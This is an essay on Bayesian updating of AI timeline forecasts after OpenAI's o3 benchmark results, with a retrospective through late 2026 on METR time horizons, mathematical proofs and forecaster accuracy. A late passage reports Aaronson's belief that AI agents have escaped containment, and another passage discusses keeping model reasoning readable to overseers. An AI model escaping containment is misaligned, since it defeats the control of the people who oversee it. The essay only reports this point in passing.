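OpenAI also announced strong results on Codeforces, SWE-bench, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. These four results and the ARC-AGI score came from the same model, so a strategist should not have treated them as independent evidence. Giving each of the five a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplying them would give 7.6, which would raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 25% to 72%.

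Multiplying like this is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether transformative AI is coming by 2030. These results probably had a common cause. Suppose all five tests mainly detect whether OpenAI has a training method that works on problems with checkable answers, and the chance that it has one is 40% if transformative AI is coming by 2030 and 20% if it isn't. Suppose also that a model trained with the method would do very well on any given test 60% of the time, and a model without it 10%.

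| | Chance if transformative AI is near | Chance if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong result | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Five strong results | 0.4 × 0.6⁵ + 0.6 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0311 | 0.2 × 0.6⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0156 | 2.0 |

After five strong results, the strategist can be almost certain that the method exists. But the method is only twice as likely to exist if transformative AI is near, so no number of similar tests can raise the likelihood ratio above two. The probability that transformative AI is near therefore rises to 40%, not 72%.

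Later research supports the idea of a common cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on FrontierMath and on a test of computer use correlate with scores on programming and research engineering, perhaps because one underlying capability affects them all. A strategist could already have suspected a link in January 2025, because OpenAI's staff had attributed o3's gains to more reinforcement learning.

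The other scores had some value. SWE-bench uses real software problems, so it was better evidence of practical usefulness than ARC-AGI's coloured grids. FrontierMath deserved less weight than it first received. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement. That access makes a high score easier to explain without a large gain in ability, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

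### What research says about benchmarks and forecasts

Some relevant research was already available when OpenAI announced o3, though it concerned extinction risk, not the date of transformative AI. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about future events. Eight expert forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers calculated each question's "value of information", the expected size of that change given how likely each answer is.

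Questions about general capability scored poorly. A well-known bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation, scored 0.27% of the maximum. A question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective.

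The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a related 2023 experiment that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. They looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds, but they could expect one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be an important source of disagreement. Both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so news of faster progress could leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

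These studies were small, and they averaged over possible answers before anyone knew the outcome. A surprising outcome can justify a larger change than that average. A shorter timeline can also change a safety team's plans even if the team's estimate of the overall risk stays the same.

In an Epoch AI survey, 421 people predicted how AI would score on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted faster gains than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People can agree about how fast scores will rise and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards AGI. If he is right, a high score is almost as likely as it would be if AGI were close,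 so the likelihood ratio is near one.

Few people who expected AI to stall took part in the survey, so it can't show how much a high score should change their views. Half of the participants expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

### The cases for a larger and a smaller update

A LessWrong commenter made the best argument for a larger update, based on how OpenAI had improved the model. The company had made large gains quickly on several kinds of problem, so it probably had a training process that it could extend with more computing and more problems with checkable answers. The commenter saw no clear reason for progress on such problems to stop at human level, but accepted another participant's point that a developer also needs a way to generate new problems. Even with that limit, a system far better than people at programming could speed up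 AI research.

A strategist who had agreed with Chollet that adding reasoning would be "very hard and unobvious" might have thought that, if transformative AI was more than six years away, there was only a 5% chance of a 75% score by December. The likelihood ratio would then be six, and the probability of transformative AI within six years would rise from 25% to 67%. But o1 had already shown in September that OpenAI could train a model to reason, so much of this update was due then, and a strategist who had already made it should not have counted it again in December.

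The case for a smaller update rests on how unusual ARC puzzles are. Another commenter compared them to chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million moves a second. That approach failed at Go because the possibilities multiply too quickly, and they may multiply even faster in scientific research. Others thought o1 was much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics and programming but no better at most other things. One argued that AI would not replace many workers until it became far more reliable. Another cited rumours that OpenAI had a working prototype of o1 by late 2023, in which case the three months between o1 and o3 would understate how long the progress took. If these arguments raise the chance of seeing this score without near-term transformative AI to 27%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and the probability of near-term transformative AI rises from 25%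 to 27%.

The comparison with chess is weak because the cheaper run made only six attempts per puzzle. The doubt about other kinds of work is stronger, since OpenAI had not shown that the new training helped where answers are hard to check. Raising the estimate from 25% to between 30% and 40% seems reasonable after all of that day's news. The argument for a larger update better supports a narrower claim, that AI would soon surpass people on problems with checkable answers. A strategist could have become much more confident in that claim without expecting the rest of the economy to change as quickly.

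### Revising the estimates in March and April 2025

The table continues the worked examples, using the ARC results alone.

| Claim | Before o3 | January 2025 | After ARC-AGI-2, March | After the released o3, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can solve unfamiliar puzzles | 60% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Transformative AI arrives by 2030 | 25% | 33% | 31% | 29% |
| o3-preview is close to general human ability | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

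In March, ARC-AGI-2 provided strong evidence against the idea that o3-preview was close to general human ability, because ARC Prize estimated that even the high-compute version would score far below the average person. If a system near general human ability had a 5% chance of scoring that low and a narrower system had an 80% chance, such a score would cut the odds that o3-preview was near general human ability by a factor of 16.

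The same result was much weaker evidence about 2030. ARC Prize had chosen puzzles that exposed the weaknesses of current models, so low scores were likely whether transformative AI was five years away or thirty. The example therefore uses a likelihood ratio of 0.9. For unfamiliar puzzles it uses 50% and 90%, because a model may handle simple new rules and still fail when a puzzle combines several.

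*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the released o3's low score among several reasons to reject very near-term AGI. That is reasonable for AGI within a year or two. But if failing a test is evidence against a claim, passing it must be evidence for the claim, because the possible changes in probability, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to zero. In the example above, a high score by December 2024 raises the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 25% to 33%. If the year had ended without one, the chance should have fallen to about 23%, a smaller change because a year without a high score was the more likely outcome.

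A test that is too hard for a whole group of models can't show how they differ, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains. Another forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, points out that every GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. Yet GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-2. The zeros show that all of these models lacked something the puzzles require, but give little indication of how close any of them had come to acquiring it.

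In March, ARC Prize also raised its cost estimate for o3-preview's cheaper run to about $200 per puzzle. With prices falling tenfold a year, the run would not match the cost of a person until the second half of 2026, a year later than the old estimate implied.

The April retest should have raised a strategist's confidence that o3 could solve unfamiliar puzzles, despite the lower score. The released o3 had no direct ARC training, so practice was a less plausible explanation for its 53%. If a model that could solve unfamiliar puzzles had a 45% chance of doing this well and one that couldn't had a 15% chance, the retest triples the odds that o3 could solve them. Its score of under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 mostly repeated what the March results had shown, so in this example the April evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for transformative AI, which lowers those odds only slightly.

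The retest also supported the claim about computing, since the released o3 did better with more effort. But ARC Prize found that on puzzles the model solved at both medium and high effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answer, so extra computing helps only on problems that a lower-effort attempt would have failed.

### From a changed forecast to a changed plan

A forecast can change without making a new plan worthwhile. Suppose a plan gains G if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and loses L if it doesn't. The plan is worth adopting when the probability of transformative AI by 2030 exceeds L ÷ (G + L).

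The December results should have changed only those timeline-based plans that become worthwhile at a probability between 25% and 40%. A plan that gains 10 units or loses 1 is worth adopting at any probability above 9%, so it was already a good idea at 25%, before o3 was announced. A plan that gains 10 or loses 8 needs a probability above 44%, so it was still a bad idea at 33% or 40%, but someone who multiplied the five scores and got 72% would have adopted it.

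Other plans depended on test-time compute, for which the evidence was much stronger. A safety team that tests a model for dangerous abilities with a few attempts per task may miss what the model can do with a thousand. Repeating some of those tests with more compute would have been worthwhile immediately, whatever the team thought about 2030. It costs some money, and the team can stop if the extra attempts reveal nothing. Regulators could also have begun drafting rules for models that become powerful by using more compute on each answer, the problem Ord raised for Forethought. A draft commits nobody to a new law, and the existing thresholds could stay in place in the meantime.

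Kidd hoped that developers would keep models' reasoning in ordinary language, and thought that giving this up for a small gain in performance could be a serious mistake. Safety researchers could also act on this hope with little effort, by asking companies to preserve readable reasoning before another method became standard.

Kidd's argument that high running costs made a sudden mass deployment less likely was a poorer basis for a plan. At the rate of decline Kidd cited, the price per puzzle would fall from $3,000 to $3 in three years. A safety team that stopped preparing for mass deployment because of the high price would have been unprepared once it fell.

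Some decisions needed much better evidence because they are hard to reverse. A foundation that spends its endowment in three years can't fund research in the fourth. A laboratory that closes a long-term research programme may lose the people who could restart it. Nikola Jurkovic's advice to drop preparatory steps and start on the important work made sense for someone who already expected AGI by 2027. But the ARC score alone was not enough to bring someone who saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 to the same view.

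In a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues give the arguments for and against preparing early for transformative AI. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and obvious. The harm from preparing too early is harder to see, because nobody can count the useful research or products that premature rules prevented. They also warn that people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending. They recommend prioritizing work that is useful on many timelines, such as building technical expertise and the capacity to test models.

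A strategist should not have treated benchmark thresholds as automatic triggers, since AI had already passed several striking ones without much change in policy. ARC's 85% threshold would have been hard to use as a trigger because o3's high-compute run exceeded it by less than one standard error, and people disagreed about whether the run should count. A strategist could have agreed in advance to review existing plans after such a score, but should not have committed to a particular response.

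### Which further tests were worth waiting for

Waiting for a test makes sense if its result could change the decision and the information is worth the delay. The plan discussed earlier requires a probability above 44%, and the current estimate is 33%. Testing a version of o3 without ARC training would have helped explain the December score. But even a good result, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.1 for transformative AI, would have raised the estimate only to about 35%, so the strategist would have rejected the plan either way.

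o3's result on ARC-AGI-2 was worth waiting for if a plan depended on o3 already being close to general human ability. ARC Prize said in December that it expected to release the new test by the end of March, and its early trial of the test suggested the result would be informative.

Tests of research work were more useful than ARC-AGI for a plan that depended on timelines. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, contains seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means the model has not improved the starting code, and 1 matches a human expert baseline. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. AI agents outperformed experts when both had little time, but the experts gained more from extra time.

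Suppose a strong result from o3 on such a test had a 60% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it wasn't. A strong result would raise the estimate from 33% to 60%, and a weak one would lower it to 20%. At 60%, the plan would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 units. A strong result has a one in three chance overall, so waiting is worth about 0.9 units on average, minus any loss from the delay. Adopting the plan at once would lose 2 units on average.

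These figures may rely too heavily on RE-Bench. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

In March 2025, METR published another measure, which estimates how long a task an AI can complete, judged by the time the task takes a person. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It is easier to forecast a date from this trend than from an ARC score. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did so later that year, using a faster doubling time of 170 days. It calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, but expressed little confidence in extending the trend that far.

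## How those updates had fared by December 2026

By December 2026, AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and the people who had reacted most strongly to o3 looked right, though a forecast can turn out well even when the reasoning behind it was bad. A strategist who treated OpenAI's five scores from December 2024 as independent evidence would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 72%. One who accounted for the scores' common cause would have put it at 40%. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the 72% forecast will look better, even though it came from wrongly treating the scores as independent.

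One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if transformative AI arrives by 2030 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A single event can't show which strategist reasoned well, because whoever thought it more likely will score better regardless of their reasoning. Nobody can score these two forecasts yet, because they still have four years to run.

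We can still check the assumptions behind a forecast, such as whether o3's gains would continue and spread beyond puzzles. We can also check whether many forecasts missed in the same direction, which would suggest a bias. But these misses are not independent, because one unexpected speed-up in AI could make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue too low at the same time.

### How long a task models can complete

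METR's task-length estimates involve no ARC puzzles. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent works. The agent is usually several times faster than a person.

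| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Released o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not reported |

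METR's figures are for the released o3, not o3-preview. METR first estimated that the model would succeed at about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a newcomer 94 minutes. METR (2026) raised that to 121 minutes after expanding the test from 170 tasks to 228. Both figures are evidence against the claim that o3 was close to general human ability, because a newcomer can go on to do much longer tasks.

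If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR found in March 2025, it would have grown from two hours for the released o3 to about 11 hours by September 2026, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra. Instead, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are from its description of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

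The longest time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. It later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and it added longer ones in November. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves.

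Equal proportional increases in the time horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, but the rise since o3 did not.

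METR's usual tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

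*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projected lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the projections convert a general benchmark score into a METR horizon. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to read "a work week" as a week of an employee's ordinary work. METR gives a similar warning, because an employee knows the project and its history, while the people METR times are new to the task.

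### FrontierMath and the open problems

OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). For every three wrong answers, these scores correspond to about one, two and 47 right answers, respectively. The odds of a correct answer doubled once in 2025, then doubled about four and a half more times in the next nine months. OpenAI's access to the problems may have inflated o3's score, in which case the gain in 2025 was larger than it appears.

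Tamay Besiroglu's forecast from before the announcement was more accurate than it first seemed. o3 appeared to reach the forecast's central figure a year early, but the score at the end of 2025 was well within its 80% range. The European AI Office employee who wrote that "we over-updated" on o3 therefore had a good case at the end of 2025, but a much weaker one by September 2026. Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for several years and was proved wrong in less than two.

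A model might have seen or guessed some of FrontierMath's numerical answers, but an open problem has no published answer to leak. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

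In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in a form that a computer could check step by step. The community behind the checking software certified the proof the next day. On 23 November, Anthropic released a further result, described in *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026). It settled a question that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the problem of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find.

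These proofs are much stronger evidence than any ARC score that models can solve problems they have not practised. Earlier in 2026, people could dismiss some of AI's results by saying that nobody had tried hard to solve the problems or that a similar solution was already in print, but neither objection applies to the Riemann hypothesis.

They also fit the claim that more test-time compute gives more ability. OpenAI's system took 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, although that does not show how far a shorter run would have got. Meanwhile, models needed less written reasoning for easier work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out a chain of thought, on tasks that included ARC puzzles. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the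 end of the decade. Gwern argued in January 2025 that companies would use expensive reasoning to train models that reach the same answers directly. That argument would predict this result, but the test does not show that OpenAI trained Astra that way.

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians ask powerful questions and find profound new fields of mathematics. Toby Ord has written that there is "very little evidence" that AI can do either. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepted this but pointed out that AI had solved a Millennium problem without either ability. Patel's reply matters more to a strategist, because the lack of important human abilities had held AI back much less than most experts assumed.

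### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored 18 months of forecasts, many of them from a forecasting panel called LEAP. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd calculated that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

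The table adds a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
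| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon at 50% reliability by the end of 2026 | about a work week by November 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Cotra made her forecast in January 2026 and by March considered it much too conservative. She had given a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours, and Astra's turned out to be roughly that long.

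Todd gave two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb quickly once they start to rise.

The o3 result was part of the faster trend, and people who expected that trend to continue made better predictions than those who expected it to fade. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress that researchers published in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. It even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

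The scoring does not show that people should have updated heavily on ARC in particular. Todd's formal forecasts date from August 2025 or later, when forecasters had many other results to go on, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, even though they underestimated the technology. Ege Erdil's doubts about benchmarks would have led one to expect this combination.

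### People who changed their minds

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a retrospective for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin recalls that short timelines "swept the AI world" after o1 and o3. Opinion swung back towards longer timelines in the second half of 2025.

Ryan Greenblatt explained one reason in an August 2025 LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. On that view, METR's 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

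That was a fair reading of the evidence in August, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour mark only about six months later. Greenblatt's estimate of about four years until AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability also began to look too long. A working month is about 167 hours, or nearly six doublings from the three hours that models reached in April 2026. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI will reach a month in early 2028, about a year and a half sooner than Greenblatt calculated.

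Opinion turned again in the winter. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. 80,000 Hours added a note to its earlier retrospective because many experts had suddenly begun to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Someone who followed the prevailing mood would have shortened their timeline, lengthened it and shortened it again within about a year. METR's trend gave little reason to lengthen it, since progress in 2025 was already faster than before.

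In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI agents escaping containment and AI solving Millennium problems as warning signs. Aaronson believed both had happened and criticised people who responded by choosing a new sign. Robin Hanson had the opposite complaint about o3, that people declare AGI whenever a machine passes the latest test. Both mistakes are easier to avoid if people write down beforehand what a result would mean and why.

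Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Chollet on these questions in 2024, still thought in early 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was a major reason. He argued that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best, because a model can try many ideas and measure which ones work, without needing a new theory.

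Patel also pointed to signs that this had begun. Anthropic reported that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Patel quoted METR, which studied the company for three months and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

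Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded that superintelligence was close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median date for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%.

They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of chips. If most ideas need large experiments, extra AI researchers will soon be waiting for computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest form of this objection, since the shortage had not yet stopped progress. He thought it could still limit progress later, so he updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research but only moderately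 towards an explosion afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, and called this the naive extrapolation.

Patel and Erdil disagree less than the ten years between their dates suggest. AI could match the best experts in every field long before it automates all work, and Patel still held in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities needed to take over white-collar jobs. Erdil had also once argued for a timeline of several decades, which is longer than 2040 implies.

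An early 2025 estimate of a 30% to 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030 would have fallen between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views in late 2026, although they were discussing a slightly different event and an earlier date. Evidence since early 2025 supports a higher estimate, but most of it comes from mathematics and AI research in 2026, so it does not show that the December 2024 scores justified that estimate at the time.

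### Chollet's technical claims

Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's December 2024 report that further progress would be "about new ideas". He was right that enlarging the old kind of language model would not be enough. GPT-4.5, a very large model without o3's reasoning training, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. His claim did worse as a forecast of what would follow o3. The four sources of progress that Todd had named in March 2025 (larger training runs, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and better software for agents) were all still working in October 2026. Companies keep their methods private, so some of the gains may have come from ideas that outsiders have not seen. ARC Prize repeated in April 2025 that new ideas were "still needed", but nobody can settle whether that was right because Chollet never said how new an idea had to be.

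Chollet claimed that systems like o3 would depend on chains of thought that people had written and labelled. Within weeks, this proved false as a general rule. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, which it had trained to reason by rewarding correct answers, without first giving it human-labelled examples of reasoning. ARC Prize published an analysis of the model on 29 January. R1-Zero still started from a network trained on a vast amount of human writing, so unlike AlphaZero, it did not learn from nothing. It is impossible to judge whether Chollet's claim was true of o3-preview itself, because OpenAI has not said what reasoning examples it used.

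The prediction that such abilities would soon compete with human work on cost held for ARC puzzles, where the price of scoring near 90% had fallen to two cents per puzzle by July 2026. The evidence from real work is less direct. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers each went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The later rate would come to about $1.8 million per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently values the agents highly, but they could still cost more than people doing the same work. Comparing costs would mean little on METR's task of designing new tests of AI, because the models produced nothing the staff could use.
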